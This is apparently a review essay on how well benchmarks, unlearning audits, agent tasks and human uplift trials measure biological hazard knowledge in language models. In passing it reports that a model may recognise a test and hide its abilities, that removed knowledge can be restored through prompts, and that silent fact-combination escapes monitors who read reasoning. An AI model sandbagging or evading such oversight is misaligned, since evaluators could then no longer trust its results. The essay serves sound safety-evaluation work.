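Low forget quality is not direct evidence of hidden knowledge, nor is high forget quality direct evidence of successful removal. After the task-vector method, Llama kept 41% of its original accuracy on direct questions. Without another route to the answers, it should have kept at most about 41% on chains that need one removed fact and one kept fact, and less if its recall of the kept facts had also worsened. It kept 36.5%, so this result gives no sign that it used facts it could not state. After NPO, the model kept 28% of its original accuracy on direct questions and 39% on chains, so some chains probably succeeded even though the model could not answer the direct question.

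RMU's high scores on Llama are a different matter. The model still had 78% of its original accuracy on direct questions, so it cannot have failed most of the other-name and shared-property questions because the facts were gone. General damage to its reasoning is the obvious suspect, but Qian and colleagues report that it kept 99.2% of its original performance on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. RMU may have disrupted the way the model handles certain kinds of question without affecting the problems in that collection. PALU did do general damage, cutting the score on those problems by half. (The paper's text also credits PALU with a forget quality of 93.0 on this model, which does not match the published table.)

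A correct answer can be just as misleading. A model that can rule out all but a few candidates for Minister for Magic has a fair chance of guessing the right one. The example about Dumbledore's students needs no stored knowledge, because the question supplies the rule and the exception, and the answer is that the person is not his student. If many failed-consequence questions are like this, low scores on that form are weak evidence of what knowledge the model retains. Gradient ascent's 88.6 would then be a bad sign, since it would mean that the model had lost the ability to follow an argument given in the question.

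The researchers tuned each method separately for each model, so the rankings partly reflect how strongly they applied each one. Human reviewers rated a sample of the questions highly, but they mainly checked whether each question broke down into the intended facts. There may still be an easier way to reach the answer.

Choi's team used the best control in these studies, asking the same kind of question about facts the model should have kept. If accuracy falls only where the removed fact matters, the removal has also affected what follows from that fact. The compositionality gap can't show this, because it excludes every multi-step question that depends on a successfully hidden fact.

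### From harmless facts to hazardous ones

None of these audits tested whether a model that had lost a hazardous fact could still use it or deduce it. *UIPE* (2025) comes closest. It argues that unlearning often falls short because models rebuild the removed content from logically related knowledge. It reports that gradient ascent and its variants worked better on WMDP, and on a set of questions about fictitious authors, when they also removed closely related knowledge. This is consistent with deduction from retained facts, but WMDP's separate multiple-choice questions don't test the consequences of particular removed facts. A method that removes more material might also lower the score even if the model had not been deducing anything.

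Results for harmless facts could underestimate or overestimate how much a model can still deduce after hazardous facts are removed. Scientific facts often follow from general principles that appear in many textbooks, which would make a removed fact easier to deduce than the name of an invented person's child. But models are trained less on combining specialised facts than on combining facts about celebrities. A model that can still make an inference about Ellen DeGeneres after unlearning might have been unable to make a similar one about an obscure technical subject even before unlearning.

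## From answering questions to carrying out tasks

Someone who wants a model's help with a biology project needs more than correct answers. The model may have to choose and run a program, detect a mistake, or tell an inexperienced person what to do next. Most public studies of these abilities are in biology. Some test models as agents, using software that lets the model search the web, run code and respond to the results over many steps. Others give people access to a model and compare their performance with that of people who have only the internet.

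Agents often fail because of small practical mistakes, even when they understand the task. Novices do much better on computer-based biology tasks with a model than without one. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, access to models made no significant difference to whether novices finished a core set of tasks.

### Choosing a program and running it

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND tested whether models could choose and operate specialised biology software, such as programs that predict a protein's structure. Much of this software is hard to use without training, so an agent that can run it could remove an obstacle for both researchers and attackers.

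The team tested seven models from early 2026, four of them closed (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) and three with public weights (DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6). Of the 61 questions, 32 asked which program does a given job. The other 29 described a project and its goal and left the model to work out which program would suit it. The researchers asked every question in both an open-ended format and a multiple-choice format that listed 53 programs. A blind guess among 53 options rarely succeeds, so the multiple-choice version avoids much of the guesswork that inflates WMDP scores.

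Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the plain questions when they had the list. All seven did slightly worse when they had to name a program themselves. The gap between recognition and recall may have been small because the models could search the web.

All seven models scored lower on the questions that described a project. Refusals explain part of the drop. The projects involved some risk, and the closed models often declined to answer or had the request blocked by a filter. Lee and colleagues call both outcomes "denials" and show them separately from wrong answers. But accuracy also fell for the models that answered nearly everything, so those models must have made more mistakes.

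This looks like a failure to apply knowledge, but the study cannot establish that, because the project questions were a separate set rather than the plain questions with a story added. They may have been harder for other reasons. KLEAR, by contrast, kept the required knowledge the same and changed only how hard it was to apply.

The researchers then gave agents the published code of two biology programs and asked them to complete a basic job with each. Agents had ten attempts at each version of a job. Automatic checks either compared the result with a known answer or tested whether the agent had used the right parts of the program and produced a plausible file. Nobody checked whether the designs would work in a living system.

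Most agents that attempted a job could do it, but few succeeded every time. Many failures came from a single mistake, such as a small calculation error or a mishandled data file. In those attempts, the agents often still described the program's purpose correctly. Grok 4.3 frequently gave up on one job because the computer had no graphics processor, even though the instructions said the computer was adequate.

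Small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 97% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will succeed in only about 54% of its attempts (0.97²⁰). Lee and colleagues think a person who checked the agent's work and asked questions could have prevented many of the failures, even without knowing the software. If so, the scores underestimate what a model and a careful user could do together.

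The team also varied how much biology the instructions contained, expecting more to help. It did for one harmless protein, where the fuller instructions supplied details that agents had been getting wrong. On the other tasks it made no consistent difference, probably because the agents were not failing for lack of biological knowledge. A better score on a biology quiz would not have predicted success on those tasks.

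The sensitive jobs produced almost no evidence about the abilities of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because both models declined or hit a filter in most attempts. The researchers expected these two to be among the most capable, and both generally did well on the harmless protein. The open models were about as reliable as the closed ones on the harmless job, but it was too basic to reveal a difference in more advanced design work.

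### Checking an agent's work automatically

An agent's work is harder to mark than a multiple-choice answer, because a task may have many correct solutions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by using a program to inspect what the agent produces. Similarly, a program could mark a wedding seating plan by checking that every guest has a chair and that no table is too full, without comparing it to a sample answer.

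The benchmark has three tasks: designing pieces of DNA, writing instructions for a laboratory robot, and solving a more sensitive design problem. The agent receives a description of the goal and suitable software, works on its own, and submits a file. A program marks the file against criteria the researchers fixed in advance, giving partial credit for each one the file meets. For the robot task, marking includes running the agent's instructions in a simulator. Because the marking needs no human judgement, other researchers can easily repeat the test on new models.

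Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. They also paid biologists to attempt the same tasks without AI. These experts had a doctorate or equivalent experience, and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in total. The table gives average scores as percentages, leaving out attempts that a model refused.

| | DNA design | Sensitive design | Robot instructions |
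|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 33 | 22 | 20 |
| Lowest-scoring model | 70 | 39 | 51 |
| Highest-scoring model | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| Models with a score | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Number of experts | 12 | 13 | 9 |

Every model with a score beat the median expert, but the median was very low on the DNA design task. The published average and percentiles imply that seven of the 12 experts scored zero or very close to it, while the other five scored about 75% or more. The weaker models roughly matched the experts who got a solution working.

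The experts' low scores are probably a poor measure of their knowledge of biology. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally do this kind of design by hand or with dedicated software, but the benchmark required a program, and several experts made coding errors. A test's format can prevent people, as well as models, from using what they know. The comparison shows that models are very good at biology tasks that can be solved by writing code, but it doesn't show that they are better biologists than the experts.

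Refusals complicate the comparison between models. Three models refused every attempt at the sensitive task, and a fourth refused more than 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on DNA design, but it refused at least half of the attempts. If the researchers had counted refusals as zero, it would have scored at most 50%.

A model sometimes refuses a task and still answers it in the same attempt. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before its release, the model wholly or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at the sensitive task, but usually still submitted a partly correct solution in those attempts. Discarding such attempts loses evidence of ability, and scoring them as zero assumes that the model withheld more than it did.

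Models did best on the two tasks with well-documented methods and worst on the sensitive one, for which no published method exists. Liu and colleagues infer that models are good at applying established techniques and weaker at inventing new ones. One task without a published method is weak evidence for a general rule. But the experts did about equally badly on that task and the robot task, so the models' lower scores are not simply due to the task being harder for everyone.

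The team also tried the robot task with a real robot. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the instructions, and a person ran them and passed any error messages back to the model. All three experiments produced the intended DNA, a better success rate than in the simulator. In the simulator, the model did not always check its work before submitting it, but with the real robot it had to keep correcting the instructions until they ran. As in RAND's study, the unaided score seems to have understated what the model could do with a little help.

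### Novices at a computer

However, people do not always get the best results a model can produce. In a 2026 study, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments various biology tests and tasks on a computer. On each task, participants worked either with access to several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, or with internet search but no AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

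The results varied widely. The table shows average scores as percentages for four of the ten tests and tasks, including ABC-Bench's DNA design task.

| Test or task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 5.4 |
| DNA design | 16.7 | 77.8 | 4.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 4.0 |
| Long virology exercise | 58.2 | 53.4 | 0.9 |

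Novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with models and without. This large gain took novices past the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert average. But only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, took the question tests, and they alternated between working with models and without. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and they typically did one long task each, either with models or without.

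Novices often scored lower with a model's help than the model scored alone. On a test of molecular biology methods, assisted novices scored 25.3% and the best model alone scored 49.2%. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, but those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A novice who cannot judge an answer may reject a correct one. Even on tasks done at a desk, a model's own score can overestimate how well an inexperienced user will do with its help.

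The novices scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, while the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models can achieve more together on some kinds of problem. The result is less convincing because a few participants had found questions from the exam posted online.

The most interesting exception is the long virology exercise, where models gave no advantage. Everyone who attempted it received the main research paper behind the problem. Zhang and colleagues think this turned the exercise from a search for information into a test of reading, so the models had less to contribute. If they are right, much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding and explaining information that the novices lacked. The result is uncertain, though, because the researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out of the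 version that people received.

### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Three of their five tasks formed a core sequence, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main measure of success.

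Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without the usual safety filters, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the outcome. Participants received goals but no instructions for reaching them. The staff who assessed their work did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant overall or on any single task, although the group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. This difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

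So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The team therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis devised after seeing the data. They estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling, but a fourfold gain is very unlikely for these users and models. People with models also got further before they stopped. Of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of people with models than without.

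Participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. The models gave usable step-by-step guidance for routine work, but often made mistakes on a task that required exact technical details. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner, but their orders were correct about as often as the other group's. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least, and 40% of participants with models never sent one a picture of their work.

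### How both results can hold

The two studies used models of the same generation, so progress in AI does not explain why one found a large benefit and the other did not. But Zhang and colleagues mostly scored answers and files, while Hong and colleagues scored physical results that also depended on skill, patience and luck.

The need for manual skill does not by itself reduce a model's relative benefit. If a model made a novice four times as likely to have a correct plan, and carrying out the plan were equally hard for everyone, the novice would also be four times as likely to succeed. The benefit shrinks if people without a model can find a good plan too. Hong's participants had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and instructional videos, so many of those without a model could probably find one eventually.

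Some invented numbers show how this might work. Suppose that 20% of internet users and 80% of model users find a correct plan in one afternoon, and that after eight weeks the figures are 70% and 90%. If one in ten people with a correct plan can carry it out, 7% of internet users and 9% of model users will succeed after eight weeks. In a trial with 75 people in each group, that is about five successes against seven, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The long virology exercise fits this account, since the models' advantage disappeared when everybody had the key paper.

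Hong and colleagues offer two further explanations. Experts write most benchmark questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong reply. Novices may also lack practice in getting good help from a model, as the participants had only four hours of training. Zhang's finding that models often did better alone than with a novice supports both explanations.

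The laboratory result is also more than a year old. For most of the trial, participants had the models available in June 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks. Newer models are considerably stronger, and people have had longer to learn to use them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of what the best models could do. However, the trial also made the work easier than it would be elsewhere, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the separate tasks into a complete project.

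### How developers weigh the evidence

Developers have to make decisions about their latest models before such trials can test them. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

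Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November conclusion but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

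To judge Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic combined automated tests with probing by experts and two trials of how much the model helped people with written biology work. The human evidence seems to matter most at the higher threshold. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's conclusion rests mainly on the model's failure to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance when people tested it. MCNAIR warns that these evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

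GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test when SecureBio tested it in April. A developer who relied on that score alone would have little reason to think that a newer model falls short of rare experts. The argument that it does therefore depends on tests that are closer to real work, but slower and much smaller.

OpenAI's published ratings are also cautious. In July 2026, its *GPT-5.6* system card said the company was treating all three models in that family as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5.6 August Update* applied the same rating to new versions of two of them. A company can treat a model this way, and add the matching safeguards, without first proving that the model would help somebody succeed in a laboratory. In September, *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, which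 is evidence about the model's willingness to help rather than its knowledge.

Anthropic handles the uncertainty partly by offering the same model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Overestimating how dangerous a model is does less harm under this arrangement, because approved researchers can still use what the safeguards block. The arrangement protects less against an underestimate, because the safeguards depend on the developer's view of how capable the model is.

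### What a cheap test can rule out

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that cheap tests can help to rule a capability out even when they cannot establish it. This answers the objection that question scores are too poor a guide to laboratory success to be worth collecting, a version of which Ho and Berg raised in their review for Epoch AI.

The hierarchy's four levels of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are theoretical arguments, tests run on a computer, trials with people in real laboratories, and actual incidents or near misses. Developing a benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on another model costs far less. A laboratory trial large enough to be informative costs millions. Researchers might manage one a year, and developers release several new models in that time. SecureBio considers Hong's trial the only one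 so far that was large enough.

A simple calculation shows why a failed test can be more informative than a passed one. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. Of the models that have it, 95% would pass a certain knowledge test. Of those that lack it, 60% would pass as well, because knowing the facts is not enough. By Bayes' rule,

P(capable | passes) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 28%,

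P(capable | fails) = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 3%.

A pass barely changes the tester's estimate, whereas a failure lowers it from 20% to 3%.

The second result depends on capable models almost always passing. If refusals, poor instructions or missing tools meant that only 60% of them passed, a failure would leave the estimate at 20% and the test would be worthless. SecureBio acknowledges that such conclusions "are only as good as the elicitation behind them", where elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. It also warns that a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do, and that a company could lower a model's scores without reducing the underlying ability. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be far worse than a false alarm, so a tester needs good evidence that capable models would pass.

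Unlearned models rarely meet that condition, and the strongest ordinary models pass most of the available tests, so there are few failures to take reassurance from. The argument works best for weaker models that answer willingly and for harder tests that the leading models still fail.

SecureBio proposes making cheap tests more useful by linking them to laboratory trials. Hong's team recorded what participants asked and where they got stuck. If a model gave bad advice about a particular step, researchers could write test questions or agent tasks about that step and check whether newer models still get it wrong. SecureBio calls such measures "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the blood tests used to predict whether a vaccine will protect people. A few expensive trials could then inform many cheap tests. SecureBio acknowledges that the link between test scores and real-world harm is still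 poorly understood. Researchers would need several trials with different models to find out which scores predict success in the laboratory.

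## What tests of combining facts would add, and what they would miss

A composition test consists of questions that a model can answer only by combining several facts. Researchers compare the model's performance on these questions with its recall of each fact alone. They have built such tests from facts about celebrities, universities and sporting events. Nobody appears to have published one for hazardous knowledge, and it is unclear whether anyone should. Such a test could reveal gaps that a recall score would not show, but it is hard to build well, and publishing its questions could be dangerous.

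### Ruling out shortcuts

A model can correctly name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year without combining the facts that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. It could associate her name with "United States", since she is American and the two appear together in many documents, or it could guess the United States, which is a good guess for almost any question about a country. Yang and colleagues, who use this example, wanted a test that models could not pass by either shortcut. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, likewise concludes that the field needs shortcut-free tests, because models frequently bypass the intermediate steps.

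For their test, SOCRATES, Yang's team began with pairs of linked facts from Wikidata that are well known separately but that few writers would have reason to combine, such as a person's birth year and the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Literature. They avoided pairs with only a few possible answers, such as blood types, and pairs with an obvious middle link, such as the country of the University of Washington.

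This left about 100,000 candidate questions. The researchers then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text and dropped every question whose first and last entities appeared in the same document under any of their known names. Only 7,232 questions remained.

Some further checks depend on the model:

- The model has to answer a separate question about each fact correctly. Otherwise a wrong answer to the combined question might only mean that it doesn't know one of the facts.
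- The researchers also ask the combined question without its starting point, for example with "the person" in place of Johansson's name. If the model still gives the right answer, they exclude the question as guessable.
- They exclude answers in which the model writes out the middle link or lists several candidates.

The score, which they call latent composability, is

composability = C / K,

where K is the number of remaining questions for which the model knows both facts, and C is the number of those it answers correctly. Apart from the exclusions, this is one minus the compositionality gap.

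Models scored about three times as high on a second set of questions that the researchers built with almost the same mix of topics but no protection against shortcuts. The researchers also examined the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used to introduce the compositionality gap. For 85% of them, the first and last entities appeared together in at least one document of a single public collection. Early measurements may therefore have understated the gap.

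Most developers do not publish their training data, so the filter can only approximate what a model has read. The training data for OLMo 7B, a small open model, is public, so Yang's team could search all of it and confirm that the first and last entities of a question had never appeared in the same passage. They found 110 questions for which OLMo knew both facts at some point in training and was probably not guessing. Even this small model could occasionally combine facts it had learned separately. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the separate facts first.

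### Why the choice of facts matters

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The table shows how often two of the best models, both from 2024, combined facts they knew without writing out any reasoning.

| Middle link | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

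The overall scores mostly reflect the questions about years, which make up 96% of the set because the filter removed so many of the others. If countries and years had counted equally, GPT-4o would have scored about 45% on those two types, compared with 7.6% overall. In their main analysis, the researchers report separate results only for countries and years because there were too few questions about cities and universities.

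They suspect that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about a country together or combined. Similarly, Karmim and colleagues found that their models combined facts only about people who had appeared in combined examples. Newer models are much better at combining facts, but a tester still can't assume that a score on one kind of fact applies to another.

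The filter would also make a hazard evaluation underestimate how much help a model can give. Facts that are useful together tend to appear together in textbooks and review articles, so dropping such pairs would leave mainly combinations that nobody needs, like a film star's birth year and a Nobel laureate. That is fine for studying how models reason, but a user benefits just as much from a useful combination the model has memorised as from one it has worked out.

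Excluding shortcuts makes more sense in an unlearning audit, because an answer the model reaches by association does not show that it still uses the removed fact.

### What the pattern of answers could show

Testing a fact both directly and in combination with other facts helps to separate cases that look the same in a recall score, but every pattern of results has more than one possible cause.

| Direct question | Combined question | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
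|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The fact is missing | The model has stored the fact but cannot access it, or is withholding it |
| Right | Wrong | The fact is present but unused | Recall is unreliable, or the model lacks another fact in the chain |
| Wrong | Right | The model uses a fact it does not state | A lucky guess, a shortcut, or a direct question that the model misunderstood |

Like the compositionality gap, Yang and colleagues' score leaves out questions whose separate facts the model failed to state. Some of those questions are the most interesting ones for a safety tester. If a model fails a direct question about a fact but answers a combined question that it could not have guessed or memorised, it is probably using the fact it failed to state.

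Letting a model write out its reasoning helps narrow down why it fails a combined question. If it answers correctly only when it can write out the steps, it has the facts but has trouble combining them silently. If writing also lets it answer a direct question it had failed, the fact was probably stored all along. If it states every fact in its reasoning and still reaches the wrong answer, it more likely has trouble applying them.

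Reporting a model's score only with written reasoning, or only without it, can mislead. GPT-4o's composability was 7.6% without written reasoning and 92.8% with it. The higher figure is closer to what a user would get. The lower one matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, since they can't see when the model combines facts without writing out the steps. A model can also use both abilities together. As *Physics of Language Models* points out, a model that makes two hops in each written step could, in principle, reason twice as deeply in the same number of steps as a model that makes one.

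### The case for testing combinations in hazardous fields

Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different fields. They argue that a harmful capability can arise from facts that are harmless separately. Similarly, someone might infer from a cake order, a cancelled dinner and a borrowed key that her friends are planning a surprise party, although none of these clues would be enough alone.

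They therefore want unlearning audits to examine how a model might rebuild a capability indirectly and how its remaining knowledge could combine, as well as whether somebody could deliberately recover what the developer removed. They show by argument that recall tests can miss capabilities a model could rebuild, but they do not measure how often models do so.

A composition test could cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations of facts. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and most of those combinations are useless. Testers would have to choose the ones that matter, and they might miss a combination that an attacker would think of.

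In a separate argument, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a user can restore knowledge a developer has removed. They imagine a model that defines a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. Its developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras, so a user can describe a big, striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again.

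In their notation, slightly simplified,

M(x) ≈ M̂(p + x),

where M is the original model, M̂ is the unlearned one, x is a question about the removed subject, and p is text in which the user supplies what is missing. Removing the concept more thoroughly doesn't help, because even a model that had never read about tigers could follow the description. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what users ask and what models answer.

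This is a good reason not to rely on unlearning alone, but it only partly supports composition tests. If a test supplied the missing concept, any model that reasons well would pass, even one whose developer had removed the concept perfectly, so the test would not distinguish good unlearning from bad. The user must also know enough to write the description, and someone who can define a tiger has less to learn about tigers from the model. It is therefore more informative to measure how much a user has to supply than whether the model can ever succeed.

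There is better experimental evidence that testing removed and retained knowledge separately can mislead. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, found that 82% of 72 recent papers on unlearning tested the two separately. They put two questions in one prompt, one about a fictitious author the model should have forgotten and one about a fictitious author it should have remembered. One unlearning method made the model refuse both questions. Another, which had learned to sort questions into the two groups, let the model answer both correctly.

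In another test, researchers replaced a wrong answer choice in ordinary academic questions with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, which appears often in the texts used for unlearning. The right answer was still available, but the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell by 28%. The original model generally did slightly better with the same change. The unlearned model had apparently become sensitive to the virus's name, which its ordinary test scores had not shown.

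These prompts put removed and retained material side by side without requiring the model to chain the facts. So do the prompts in BLUR, a later benchmark that *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes. But chained questions could expose a related weakness. Thaker and colleagues showed that a simple filter that blocks any question or answer containing a forgotten author's name gets an almost perfect score on the standard test. Such a filter would miss a chained question that depends on a forgotten author but doesn't name them in the question or the answer.

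### Whether other tests already do the job

A test of combining facts is much less necessary when models can reason in writing, because a strong model's recall of the individual facts then predicts most of its results on simple chains. Yang and colleagues found almost no questions that GPT-4o could answer without written reasoning but not with it. Web search may further narrow the gap between recalling facts and combining them, because it puts missing facts in the prompt, where models can combine them more easily.

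Harder kinds of use differ from simple chains of facts. In the RAND study, Lee and colleagues gave their agents web search, and the agents still did worse on questions that described a project than on plain ones, although the two sets were not matched. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that reasoning models are better at troubleshooting biological procedures, so reasoning clearly helps with more than simple chains, but this does not show that it closes the gap.

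Evaluators could also test whole tasks instead of asking combined questions. Liu and colleagues argue that factual questions give limited insight into complex work, and that agents should be tested with the tools they would have in practice. They also want benchmark tasks to match successive steps on a path to harm, so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete all of them. A model that finishes a realistic task has used the knowledge the task required, so evaluators don't have to infer this from its answers to factual questions.

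A failed task is harder to interpret. The agent may have lacked a fact, failed to connect two facts it had, or mishandled a file. A composition test could help distinguish the first two causes and would be cheaper to run than a realistic task. It would probably be most useful for explaining failures on realistic tasks, since a high score would be weaker evidence of danger than success on the tasks themselves.

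Grouping ordinary questions by task is a simpler alternative. Suppose a model correctly answers only 25 of 100 cookery questions, but those 25 cover every step of making a soufflé. Its score is low, yet it could guide someone through the recipe. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) make this argument about biological threats in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. They group questions by the tasks an attacker would have to complete, so that evaluators can see clusters of dangerous knowledge that an average score would hide. This would not show whether the model can connect the answers without a person's help.

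No written test measures physical skill. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access to models made no significant difference to whether novices completed the core tasks. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute how much protection the need for physical skill provides. They argue that models can describe the elements of successful technical work in words, and that safety assessments that assume otherwise may create a false sense of security. If they are right, written tests of combining facts deserve more weight.

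### The risk of publishing the questions

A question that combines several harmless facts reveals more than a question about one of them, because it shows that the facts belong together. In a hazardous field, an attacker may lack that connection. WMDP was publishable because it asks about knowledge near a hazard instead of the hazard itself, but this approach would be less effective at making a composition test safe to publish. If Barez and colleagues are right that danger can come from the combination, checking each fact separately for safety would not be enough.

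The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) offers a way to publish some of the work. The forum, an industry body, worries that publication could spread dangerous information and draw attention to ways of misusing AI. It recommends that developers publish the research question, the general method, the main results and an example question with hazardous details removed. It also recommends sharing sensitive methods and detailed accounts of possible attacks only with trusted experts, and restricting access to private test sets and specific model weaknesses even further.

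The forum also reports that some experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and a negative result reveals less. By the same reasoning, a developer that finds a dangerous capability may publish only the overall level of risk. In either case, outsiders who cannot see the questions cannot tell whether the developer ruled out shortcuts, which changed scores threefold in Yang's experiment.

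### What public hazard evaluations do now

No public hazard evaluation appears to test both whether a model can recall facts and whether it can combine those same facts. The RAND study comes closest because it includes both plain questions and project questions, but the two sets are not matched.

Other evaluations also use unrelated material to test knowledge and its application. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) used WMDP to test recall and a separate set of 108 questions to test whether the model could find mistakes in laboratory procedures. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could answer knowledge questions and whether they could write instructions for common laboratory techniques. SecureBio's question sets range from general biology to practical troubleshooting.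 If a model does well on knowledge and badly on application in any of these, the reason may be that the application questions require facts the knowledge questions did not cover.

Unlearning research has the same gap for hazardous knowledge. The chained audits described earlier all used harmless facts. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a study of removing hazardous capabilities, still uses accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions as its main measure of forgetting.

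Developers may have unpublished paired tests. Ho and Berg found that companies reveal little about many of their biological evaluations, perhaps to avoid spreading dangerous information. So outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has measured how often a model's recall of hazardous facts differs from its ability to combine them.
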